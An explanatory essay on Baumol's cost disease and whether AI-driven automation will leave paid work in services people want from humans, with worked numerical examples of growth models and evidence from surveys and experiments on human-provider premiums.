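# Whether demand for human-performed services and Baumol effects will preserve work under AI

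## Baumol's cost disease and the move of work into services

Cost disease, or the Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative price of services whose productivity (output per hour of work) grows more slowly than in the rest of the economy. Their share of spending often rises too. The economist William Baumol described the effect in the 1960s, first for theaters and orchestras and then for whole economies. He used it to explain why college tuition and city budgets kept climbing while manufactured goods became relatively cheaper.

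The effect has since become part of an argument about artificial intelligence. If AI comes to perform most production, its products would become cheap, and people would spend more of the income left over on services that machines cannot perform or that buyers want from a human. Paid work would then survive in those services. The economist Alex Imas makes a version of this argument in *What will be scarce?* (2026), comparing the change to the earlier movement of American workers off farms and into factories and offices.

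The argument rests on three premises, any of which could fail while the others hold. The work that machines do not perform must stay essential to the rest of the economy. People must value having a human provider for its own sake, at least where a machine could match the result. Demand for such services must grow large enough to employ most workers at good wages.

### From the concert hall to the whole economy

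Baumol and his Princeton colleague William Bowen set out to explain why performing arts organizations kept spending more than they earned. They found a more general cause than the obvious suspects, lavish productions and union demands. In *Performing Arts*, Baumol and Bowen (1966) noted that output per hour in the American economy had risen by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century. A car maker whose workers produce 2 percent more each year can pay them 2 percent more without raising the cost of a car. An orchestra can't offset raises this way, because in live performance "the end product is the labor of the performer." Their best-known example, which appears in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. It takes three hours of labor, 45 minutes from each of four players, and nobody has found a way to reduce that by much.

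An orchestra could refuse to raise pay, but its players can find other work. Peter Albin, an economist who reviewed *Performing Arts* when it came out, wrote that either someone finances the growing wage bill or live performance declines for lack of talent. If pay does keep up, rising 2 percent a year, the cost of a concert doubles relative to the cost of a car in about 35 years, even though the same number of players perform for the same length of time.

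In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) extended the reasoning to an economy with two sectors. Output per hour never changes in the "nonprogressive" sector, which produces services, and grows at a constant rate *r* in the "progressive" sector, which produces goods. Labor is the only cost, and wages are equal in both sectors, since workers would otherwise leave the one that pays less. Because the cost of one unit of output is the wage divided by output per hour, the cost of a service relative to a good depends only on the ratio of the two productivities, and it rises at rate *r* without limit. This result holds however fast money wages grow, as long as they grow at the same rate in both sectors.

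### An example with 100 workers

The effect of a rising price on where people work depends on how buyers respond. In the simplest case, they keep buying the same amount.

Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit a year, either of goods or of services, and people consume the two in equal quantities. Fifty workers then make goods and 50 provide services. If goods productivity quadrupled and no one changed jobs, the economy would have 200 goods but only 50 services, and buyers would have no use for the extra goods. Workers therefore move into services until 20 workers make 80 goods and 80 workers provide 80 services. Output of each has risen from 50 to 80. More generally, if one worker can make *p* goods a year, the number of workers in services is 100*p*/(1 + *p*).

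| Goods per worker | Workers in goods | Workers in services | Output of each | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 60% |
| 16 | 5.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 18% |
| 64 | 1.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 5% |

Output of goods and services cannot pass 100 each, however productive goods-making becomes, because 100 workers can provide at most 100 services and the two are produced in fixed proportions. Everyone still works, but growth slows. Baumol derived the growth rate for the case of fixed proportions. In this example it equals *r*, the growth rate of goods productivity, multiplied by the share of workers still making goods. If goods productivity grows at 2 percent a year, total output grows at 1 percent at first, at 0.4 percent once productivity has quadrupled, and eventually at almost zero. Aghion, Jones and Jones later built this limit into models of automation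 in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

Full employment and slow growth both occur here because services take people's time, and the supply of time is fixed. After the first quadrupling, a worker's pay buys four times as many goods as before but no more services, since a year of work still pays for a year of someone else's work. In the mix that people consume, pay rises from half a unit each of goods and services to 0.8 of a unit each, and it can never exceed one unit of each.

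This result depends largely on the assumption of equal quantities. Economists describe the general case with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one good or task replaces another. In the example it is zero, so people do not give up any services however far the price of goods falls. Whenever it is below one, a good that becomes abundant takes a smaller share of spending, and workers move toward what remains scarce. If it is exactly one, spending shares do not change, so when goods productivity quadruples, 50 workers remain in services and people consume 200 goods and 50 services. If it is two, people switch to the cheaper goods so readily that only 20 workers remain in services.

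Cost disease does not guarantee jobs, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Baumol showed that a service whose buyers are sensitive to price would shrink relative to the rest of the economy and might eventually vanish. Large, stately houses had nearly disappeared when he wrote, because they took so much labor to run. Hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes had become a small luxury trade, and he expected amateurs to take over more of music, theater and craft. By contrast, he thought people would keep paying for retailing and higher education as costs rose.

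Spending shares can also shift because people become richer, even if prices stay the same. This is the *income effect*. For example, a family might eat out more often after a raise even though restaurant prices haven't changed. The *price effect* is the shift in spending shares that occurs when some goods become cheaper relative to others. The 100-worker example has only a price effect, because its consumers want equal quantities however rich they are. Imas relies mainly on the income effect, citing estimates that it accounts for most of the historical movement between sectors.

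### The American record

Farming shows how far the process can go. Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005), in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, put agriculture at 41 percent of the American workforce in 1900, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 1.9 percent in 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Report on the American Workforce*, gives a slightly lower starting share of about 38 percent. Farm output grew greatly over the century, but farms needed far fewer people to produce it, and Americans spent a falling share of their income on food.

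Excluding the Second World War, manufacturing's share of nonfarm jobs peaked at 32 percent in May 1953, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share then fell even as the number of factory jobs grew, because total employment grew faster. Factory jobs peaked at 19.6 million in June 1979 and were down to 12.8 million by June 2019. The economics blog Cafe Hayek calculated from Federal Reserve data that manufacturing's share was 8.2 percent in 2024 (*Percentage of Nonfarm Workers in America Employed in Jobs Classified as "Manufacturing"*, 2025). In 1967, while factory employment was still rising, Baumol wrote that manufacturing might absorb an ever smaller proportion of the labor force.

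The share of U.S. workers in services rose from 31 percent in 1900 to 78 percent in 1999, according to the *Report on the American Workforce*. More recent figures are not directly comparable because they cover only nonfarm payrolls, but they also show a rise. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Serving up employment data on Pi Day* (2026), private services and government together make up about 62 percent of payroll jobs in 1950 and 86 percent in 2025. Education and health services alone employed 23.5 percent of workers outside agriculture in 2025, according to the bureau's *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries*.

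Prices have behaved much as Baumol predicted. In *Baumol's Diseases*, William Nordhaus examined American industries between 1948 and 2001 and found that relative prices clearly rose in those with slow productivity growth. Their output also fell relative to that of other industries. Buyers cut back somewhat on the products that had become more expensive, so the equal quantities in the 100-worker example are a simplification.

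This history is encouraging for anyone who hopes that work will survive AI, but it is a limited guide. People who left farms and factories could move into services because machines were bad at providing them, and it is disputed whether AI will change that.

### Two reasons a service may stay human

Baumol attributed slow productivity growth to the role of labor in an activity. Air conditioner buyers do not know or care how much labor went into the product, so manufacturers can keep reducing the amount. In teaching, people judge quality partly by the amount of labor itself, which is why parents worry about a class of 50. Baumol treated labor's role as a feature of the activity's technology, but his examples do not distinguish between two reasons why a person might still do the job.

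People may keep doing a job because no machine can do it well enough, or because buyers do not want a machine to do it, however well it performs. A school might employ a teacher because software teaches badly, or because families want their children to spend the day with an adult who knows them. In 1967 this distinction mattered little, because the teaching machines and closed-circuit television that Baumol mentioned were poor enough substitutes that both reasons led to the same forecast. Imas separates the two reasons and expects human work to last mainly where the value of a service depends on a person providing it.

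AI threatens the technical reason. If a machine can tutor or diagnose as well as a person at lower cost, and buyers do not mind using it, then productivity in that service no longer grows slowly. The price falls and workers have to find other jobs, as farm workers once did. In the 100-worker example, output no longer has a ceiling, and the 80 people who were providing services are no longer needed. An argument for continued employment that relies on what machines cannot do therefore weakens as machines become able to do more.

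People can still prefer human service as machines improve. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, gives the example of the player piano. Edwin Votey invented it in 1895, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payments for more than a decade, and the United States still has about 1.9 million waiters. These examples are suggestive, but waiters also carry plates, which tablets cannot do, so part of their job may survive for technical reasons. The preference for people also depends on price. The same essay acknowledges that recorded sound put cinema musicians out of work and that most people buy mass-produced furniture.

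### Jobs, wages and labor's share

"Preserving work" can mean at least three things: that people have jobs, that those jobs pay wages with good buying power, or that workers as a group keep their share of national income. Economists call this the *labor share*. The rest of national income goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and land.

Wages can rise and employment can hold steady while labor's share of income falls. Suppose workers receive 60 of an economy's total income of 100, and automation then raises total income to 1,000 and doubles wages, with everyone still employed. Workers now receive 120, but their share of income has fallen from 60 percent to 12 percent. Whether that counts as a success depends on which outcome one cares about and on who owns the machines.

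Employment can stay high while wages fall if displaced workers crowd into the few occupations still open to them. But EIG acknowledges that competition with AI could also reduce employment by pushing the value of what some workers produce below the lowest wage they would accept.

Jobs and wages both grew over the twentieth century. The American workforce expanded from 24 million to 139 million, according to the *Report on the American Workforce*, and the hourly pay of production workers in manufacturing rose from about $3.80 in 1909 to $13.90 in 1999, in 1999 dollars. Wages and salaries seem to have leveled off in the last quarter of the century, although total compensation, which includes benefits, kept rising.

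We cannot tell from Baumol's model whether such a combination would survive AI. The model assumes that everyone has a job and that labor is the only cost, so workers receive all of the economy's income however productive goods-making becomes. It leaves out machines that earn income for their owners. Imas, who includes such machines, claims only that labor's share of income will not fall to zero, though it may well shrink as automation proceeds. Imas's reason is that richer people will keep spending a substantial part of their income on services in which the human provider is part of what they are buying.

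## Growth models in which unautomated work is the bottleneck

Aghion and colleagues added capital, meaning machines and computers, to Baumol's model. In their version, output depends on a large number of tasks. Capital performs the automated tasks, and workers perform the rest.

In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so a surplus of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. Every unautomated task is a *bottleneck task*, whose limited supply holds back total output however abundant everything else becomes. The model thus assumes that unautomated work stays essential, and derives the effects on wages and labor's share of income. It has no unemployment because everyone in it works.

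### The race between automation and cheaper goods

Let β be the fraction of tasks that machines perform, *K* the amount of capital, *L* the number of workers and *A* general productivity. Capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks and labor over the others. Output is then

*Y* = *A* × [β^(1−ρ) × *K*^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ is negative and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1−ρ). If capital and labor each earn what one more unit would add to output, income divides as follows:

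capital share ÷ labor share = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (*K*/*L*)^ρ

As machines take over more tasks, β rises and so does capital's share. But capital accumulation raises *K*/*L*, which lowers capital's share because ρ is negative. This is the same price effect that moved Baumol's workers into services. Aghion and colleagues describe these as opposing effects and say that economists do not yet know enough about automation to predict which will be larger.

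For example, if ρ is −1, so that the elasticity is one half, and *A* and *L* are both 1, output is 1 ÷ [β²/*K* + (1−β)²].

| Tasks automated (β) | Capital (*K*) | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 67% | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19.8 | 20% | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 162 | 66.7 | 67% | 44 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 99.2 | 99% | 98 |

Between the top two rows, automation outpaces investment. Labor's share drops from two thirds to one fifth, yet the wage more than doubles because output is so much larger. With 162 units of capital, labor's share returns to two thirds and the wage is 44. All the workers now do just a tenth of the tasks, and their labor is the scarcest input in the economy, so further investment mostly benefits them. Output cannot exceed 100 while β stays at 0.9, however much capital the economy adds.

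Automation also needs enough capital to be worthwhile. With 90% of tasks automated (β = 0.9) but only 2 units of capital, output would be 2.4, less than in the half-automated economy, so firms would leave the extra tasks to people.

Aghion and colleagues then simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the automated fraction approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at around one third, leaving labor with about two thirds even as the fraction of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero.

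This is probably the most encouraging result in the literature for workers, but it holds only under strict conditions. Machines must improve only by taking on new tasks, and automation must not outpace investment, a condition that Aghion and colleagues credit to the economist Pascual Restrepo. Suppose, with the same elasticity of one half, that an economy invests 20 percent of its output and that 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks annually, growth settles at 2 percent and labor keeps 65 percent of income. If they take over 10 percent annually, growth settles at 15 percent and labor's share falls toward zero. Wages still rise by about 10 percent a year in the second case, because total income grows faster than labor's share of it shrinks.

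If machines can perform the last task too, the ceiling disappears and output becomes proportional to capital. Growth then accelerates for as long as machines keep improving. In the example, 10,000 units of capital would produce about 10,000 units of output instead of 99. Workers could still do any task as well as one unit of capital, but they would earn only what that unit earns, which is 1, compared with 98 in the last row of the table.

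A similar contrast appears between occupations that AI automates partly and those it may automate fully. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that there are more radiologists today, on higher pay, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised against training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating three quarters of their tasks can raise the value of the rest. For Uber drivers, AI may take over the whole job, in which case their pay falls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the optimistic case in May 2026, saying that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent (quoted in Gans, *The Last Ten Per Cent*).

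### How quickly the weak links might go

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to date this process. They call bottleneck tasks "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. To measure past automation, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate when machines took them over. By this count, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over an average of a little under 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. They infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

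That inference depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the historical rate of automation. If the true rate is half that estimate, the estimated minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Data on the past cannot settle whether machines will ever perform the last few tasks, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

| Tasks left to people | Labor share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
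|---|---|---|
| Always 3% | Rises to 100% | Slows to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year |
| Ever fewer, but never none | Stays near 64% | Accelerates |
| None after some date | Falls to zero | Explodes |

If even 3 percent of tasks are never automated, workers eventually receive all of the economy's income, for the same reason that they received 99 percent of it in the last row of the earlier table. However, these tasks also keep growth slow.

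The three paths look alike for a long time. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above their old trend. Jones and Tonetti also run a faster version, in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing. In that version, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

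These estimates are still changing. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 at 19 percent instead of 13. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a later version that lowers the elasticity to 0.2. In that version's fast case, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

### Why infinite software would add so little

The most quoted result from this work is that an infinite supply of software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer. Software accounts for roughly 2 percent of GDP. If a group of tasks has a share *s* of GDP and its output becomes infinite, Jones and Tonetti show that total output is multiplied by

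(1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of one half, the multiplier is 1/0.98, a gain of 2 percent. With their preferred 0.3, the gain is below 1 percent. The example with 162 units of capital follows the same formula: capital earned one third of income there, and unlimited capital would raise output by half, from 67 to 100.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, and find that an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by about 18 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar figure from Jones's published essay, a 19 percent gain from replacing cognitive labor that makes up half of all inputs. But these results are very sensitive to the elasticity. If it were 0.75 instead of 0.3, infinite cognitive work would more than triple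 GDP, and if it were 1, the gain would be infinite.

Some evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. Computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even as computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if cheap computing cannot replace other inputs. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. But all of this evidence comes from a period when computers could do only a limited set of tasks. The 2 percent figure likewise covers only what software does now. Software that could also do accounting or drive trucks would raise β, a gain the formula does not count.

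A low growth rate can also accompany large improvements in how people live. Coey (2025) imagines an economy that produces only houses and computer code. As code becomes abundant, its price falls sharply and it counts for less in measured growth, which can fall to zero even after people have become far richer. Similarly, in the earlier table with β at 0.9, growth falls toward zero as output nears 100, but by then the economy is about 37 times as large as in the top row. Coey's argument applies less to the 2 percent estimate for software, which is a total gain and not a growth rate. That estimate could still be too low if abundant code led to new products that replace some of what is scarce, and Coey expects strong incentives to invent them.

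Coey (2026) finds several gaps in the Jones–Tonetti model, including the lack of such incentives, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also has no separate category for AI that improves AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) do model feedback between different kinds of research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In one of their simulations, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

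### If no essential work needs a person

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents the main challenge to the idea that bottlenecks will protect workers. Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any job, including physical work through machines, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if that work expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Energy production, logistics and science are likely examples. Work is "supplementary" if growth can continue without more of it and without its price soaring. Restrepo suggests hospitality and the arts as examples.

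All bottleneck work is eventually automated, though people may continue to do some of it alongside machines. If people alone did an essential task while the rest of the economy grew, the price of their work would rise until it exceeded the cost of the compute needed to do the same task, and firms would switch to compute.

Once compute can do a job, an employer will pay a worker no more than the compute would cost. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise employers would automate their work too. In the fully automated version of the earlier example, a worker earned 1 whether the economy had 20 units of capital or 10,000. Labor's share of income was about 5 percent in the smaller economy and 0.01 percent in the larger one. More generally, Restrepo finds that wages stay positive but labor's share tends to zero as compute grows.

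Labor's share of income could stay high for a while even after AI became able to do everything, unless AI needs far fewer operations than a brain for the same work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would therefore perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as those computers. In the very long run, according to estimates Restrepo cites, computing capacity could reach 10^54 operations per second.

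Restrepo also argues that workers as a group end up with higher wages than before AI. If a small, representative group moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, their output would be worth their old wages. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone efficiently. So their wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as before.

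The argument is valid for the comparison it makes, which starts from an economy with no compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in their published reply, *Discussion*, that today's economy is already partly automated, and that workers might lose in moving from there to full automation. The earlier example supports this, since the wage is 1 with no machines, 1.8 in the half-automated economy, and 1 again under full automation. Workers end up no worse off than without machines, but they lose everything they gained from being a bottleneck. The argument also fails if land or minerals are scarce, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

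Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually if compute is what limits automation. If the limit is new AI capabilities and firms have compute to spare, a group of workers' pay in his model drops suddenly when AI learns the last of their tasks. Thompson and colleagues think the supply of compute may grow slowly, because chip performance per dollar is improving more slowly than it once did. They cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than computer vision for decades at many tasks it can already perform.

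### What divides the models

Thompson and colleagues also question whether AI could do every job even in principle. They argue, for example, that no amount of compute would produce a substitute for athletes, because fans value human struggle and achievement.

Tasks that are never automated, such as professional sport, do not by themselves preserve labor's share of income. Thompson and colleagues show that an economy can grow forever without automating every task, as long as the remaining tasks are not essential. In that case, the value of an extra hour of human work stays within a limit, and labor's share still tends to zero. Athletes as a group would keep a large share of income only if sport kept becoming more valuable as other things became abundant.

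Thompson and colleagues' objection to constant returns is more fundamental. Restrepo assumes that doubling compute and labor doubles output, including the satisfaction that consumers get from it. That rules out the income effect, but they note that people shift their spending toward health care, entertainment and education as they become richer. If spending kept shifting toward services that only people can provide, labor's share would not have to vanish.

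Capital's share of income goes to 100 percent when machines can do everything, both in Jones and Tonetti's simulations and in Restrepo's. Jones and Tonetti leave open whether some essential task will always need a person, while Restrepo assumes from the start that none will. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, whereas in Jones's slower calibration this happens in the 2040s or later. If the earlier date is right, the only lasting bottlenecks would be services for which buyers insist on a human.

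## Services people want from a human: care, craft, status and authenticity

In a reply to Imas, the economist Philip Trammell calls goods *human-intrinsic* if buyers value them partly because a human provides them. One test for such a good or service is whether the buyer would still pay more for a person if a machine gave the same result.

How much extra customers would pay for a human also matters. Suppose a machine cuts hair for $10 and a barber, whose cuts are no better, charges $30. A customer who would pay $15 extra for a barber prefers a person but will still use the machine. If wages elsewhere double and the barber has to charge $60 to stay in business, only customers who would pay at least $50 extra will come. Cost disease therefore reduces demand for human service wherever a machine offers an alternative, unless the premium people will pay rises with their incomes.

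### Applying the test

Demand for human chess has persisted even though machines play better. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs are now far stronger than any human player. People still follow human tournaments because they want to see what a person can achieve against another person, which a stronger machine cannot provide.

Haircuts are a less clear case. Some customers enjoy the conversation or trust a barber who knows them, but many just want the cut. For now, barbers keep their work mainly because no machine cuts hair well enough.

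Most patients would not accept a less accurate diagnosis in order to get it from a doctor, but they might still want a doctor to explain a frightening result. A hospital could leave the diagnosis to a machine and the conversation to a person, so demand for a human is often better judged by task than by occupation.

In end-of-life care, a machine might manage pain well and even recognize distress sooner than a nurse would. But some patients want another person to feel something of what they are going through, and software that only detects emotion doesn't offer that. Similarly, people may admire a painting partly because of the life and effort behind it.

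Some people also believe that a human *ought* to do certain work, whatever the customer prefers. A defendant might welcome a quick verdict from a machine while the public insists on a human judge. This belief would protect jobs through laws and professional rules, even if nobody paid extra for a human. It is most likely to last when it does not depend on how well the work is done. Someone who wants a human judge because humans can explain their decisions would have less reason to object if a machine explained its decisions better.

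Preferences for human service have a similar weakness, since few people want a human however much worse the service is. Tastes can also change. People who grow up with good AI tutors might come to see a human teacher as second best.

### Status and exclusion

Part of the premium for human work may come from status. A status good is one that people value because others want it and cannot have it. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, represent this by adding a second term to what an object is worth to a buyer:

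value = own taste + α × (excluded person's taste − own taste)

The second term counts only if the excluded person wants the object more than the buyer does. α measures how much the buyer enjoys having what that person cannot. If α is 0.5, a T-shirt that a buyer would otherwise value at $4 is worth $5.50 to that buyer when someone who values it at $7 cannot get one.

In the first experiment, 118 people who had just earned $15 for another task wrote down the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone who had bid more bought a shirt at that price, so nobody had a reason to understate their bid. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to decide who would lose the chance to bid. The median bid was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others, although the paper's summary gives the overall increase as nearly 50 percent.

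In another of their experiments, 100 people online bid on a print of a painting by one of the researchers. The median bid was $4 when everyone could buy and $6 when only 60 people, chosen at random, could. Imas has described this as nearly doubling, but that is true only of the 53 percent of participants who bid more when purchases were limited. Their median bid rose from $5 to $9.

A larger online experiment, with 446 bidders, tested whether other people's unmet desire was the cause. Each bidder was grouped with three other people. Bidders who learned that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did raised their bids by an average of 68 cents when the number at risk of exclusion went from one to three. Bidders who learned that the others wanted it no more than they did showed no significant change.

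These results concern exclusivity, and a machine-made product can be exclusive too. Imas and Madarász mention the clothing brand Supreme, which sells fairly standard clothes at high prices by limiting the quantity. To connect exclusivity with human work, Imas cites a newer experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints whose descriptions mentioned different amounts of AI involvement. Being the only copy rather than one of many added 44 percent to the value of human-made work and 21 percent to the value of AI-generated work.

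Imas attributes the difference to AI work seeming reproducible however few copies exist. The essay gives no sample size or margin of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference is. Art is also a favorable case for human work, because art buyers probably care more than most buyers about who made what they buy.

Small purchases like these can reveal a motive, but they are weak evidence of how a whole economy would spend its money. The participants were spending $10 or $15 on a single object, with money the experimenters had just given them. Employment depends on how many such things people buy in a year at prices that cover someone's wages, and on what they give up to afford them.

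Exclusivity can reduce employment. Imas and Madarász calculate that a seller whose prints cost at least $2 each to supply would earn more by turning away 40 percent of potential customers at random, while producing fewer prints. Exclusivity supports work more reliably when the scarce thing is a person's time, as with a tailor who can take only a few clients.

A broader argument is that as machines improve, people will go back to buying human labor for status. If machines could make everything for almost nothing, possessions would no longer set anyone apart, but another person's attention would still be scarce. Beachfront land and old master paintings would also be scarce, however, and Imas acknowledges that land, energy and computing power may absorb much income.

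### Authenticity and what people pay for it

People tend to think less of a work when they believe a machine made it. In studies reviewed in *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants rated the same paintings as less beautiful, less profound and worth less when a label attributed them to AI, even when they said they could not tell AI works from human ones. Researchers have found similar effects for music and news headlines. Because only the label changes, these experiments come close to holding the result fixed, which the test for a human-intrinsic service requires. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that readers also give lower ratings to writing that a person produced with AI's help, and that several attempts to remove the effect failed.

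However, people who rate a work lower won't necessarily pay less for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people assess a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI, then asked how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their ratings but not the money or work they would give, even among participants who said they valued human writing. In *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, Porter (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are."

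One experiment with one story cannot settle the matter. Someone halfway through a story may want to know how it ends regardless of who wrote it, and might still choose a human author when buying a book. But the result is a reason not to treat ratings as a measure of demand, since most of the label studies record what people say about a work without requiring them to spend money or time on it.

Fine art provides evidence from real purchases, though it can mislead. EIG gives the example of a painting that had sold for $2 million as a Picasso but turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. Its owner was unhappy, even though it looked just like the real thing. But the forger was presumably human too, and the owner had paid for work by Picasso in particular. A premium for one famous artist does little for other people's wages.

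Buyers can pay a premium for human work only if they can recognize it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that buyers increasingly cannot tell from the work alone whether a person made it, so sellers need a way to prove it. Without proof, a seller of AI work could claim human authorship and collect the same premium. Proof costs money, which makes human work even more expensive. The paper describes Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI-generated submissions, as an early sign of a separate market for human art, but not as evidence that buyers will keep paying more.

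This problem is smaller for face-to-face services, because customers can see that a barber or a nurse is human, at least until robots become much more lifelike. If a preference for people does preserve work, it is therefore more likely to preserve in-person services than writing or illustration sold online.

### Care and the superhuman therapist

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked Americans about automating 940 occupations. They wanted to separate objections based on performance, which fade as technology improves, from objections of principle, which persist however capable the technology becomes, according to the abstract of *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that the survey had 2,357 respondents. Respondents accepted automation for about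 30 percent of occupations today, and for 58 percent when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a person.

Better performance lowered the proportion of occupations that people would not automate from 70 percent to 42 percent, a drop of about two fifths. Some of the remaining resistance is presumably principled, but some respondents may have doubted that AI could ever be that good. The percentages count occupations rather than workers, so we cannot infer from them how many jobs the objections might protect.

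The survey measures what people find acceptable, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves. Someone could object to AI therapists and still talk to one when no human therapist is available. Objections that don't change what people buy can still affect employment if voters turn them into law.

Restrepo argues that a good enough machine would overcome the preference for people, even in therapy. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human if an AI could do everything the world's best therapists do, knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was available at any time. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from superhuman medical care because it lacked the human touch. In his growth model, a machine can make up for the missing human touch with more computing power.

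Restrepo's argument is persuasive about the child, since most parents would give up a great deal of human warmth for a better chance of recovery. But the test for a human-intrinsic service assumes equal results, and Restrepo's imagined doctor and therapist give much better ones. A patient could prefer a human when results are equal and still choose the machine when its results are far better.

Therapy is a harder case because patients go for different reasons. Those who want relief from anxiety have good reason to choose an AI if it provides more relief, but a more skilled AI cannot replace a human for patients who want another person to know what has happened to them and to care about it. Restrepo's model rules out a preference for humans that no improvement in AI could overcome. Chess suggests that such preferences exist, since people still watch human players after decades of improvement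 in chess programs.

Answering Restrepo on therapy would require evidence from patients who had tried both human and AI therapy, got results at least as good from the AI, and still paid more for a person. That premium would also have to persist as the AI improved. Surveys about today's chatbots cannot show this, because people who reject a mediocre chatbot may be objecting to its quality.

### When people can choose the machine

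Hiring provides rare evidence of what people do when they can choose between a human and an AI. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, by an AI voice agent, or by whichever of the two they chose. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

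eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who were given a choice picked an AI interviewer over a person. They did so even though applicants rated the AI as significantly less natural and technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of its interviews. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, although professional recruiters had expected them to work less well.

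Applicants may have chosen the AI interview largely because they could book it sooner. If so, most of them did not value a human interviewer enough to wait for one. That is useful evidence about one kind of service, but people choosing a nurse for a dying parent might decide very differently. Applicants sit through an interview to get a job, not for company, and some nervous applicants may prefer a machine.

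In the experiment, automating interviews also created more work for recruiters, who took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as notes from human ones. The recruiters kept a role mainly because the company wanted a person to make the decision, rather than because applicants wanted human contact.

### Jobs that outlived their automation

Imas's first example is Starbucks, which tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seating had persuaded more customers to stay.

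A company's reversal of its own cost-cutting is stronger evidence than a survey. But Starbucks changed the cups, the seats and the staffing together, so its experience does not show how much customers value the barista alone. More baristas may also mean shorter lines. A better test would compare two equally comfortable cafes, one with baristas and the other with machines that made and served the drinks just as quickly.

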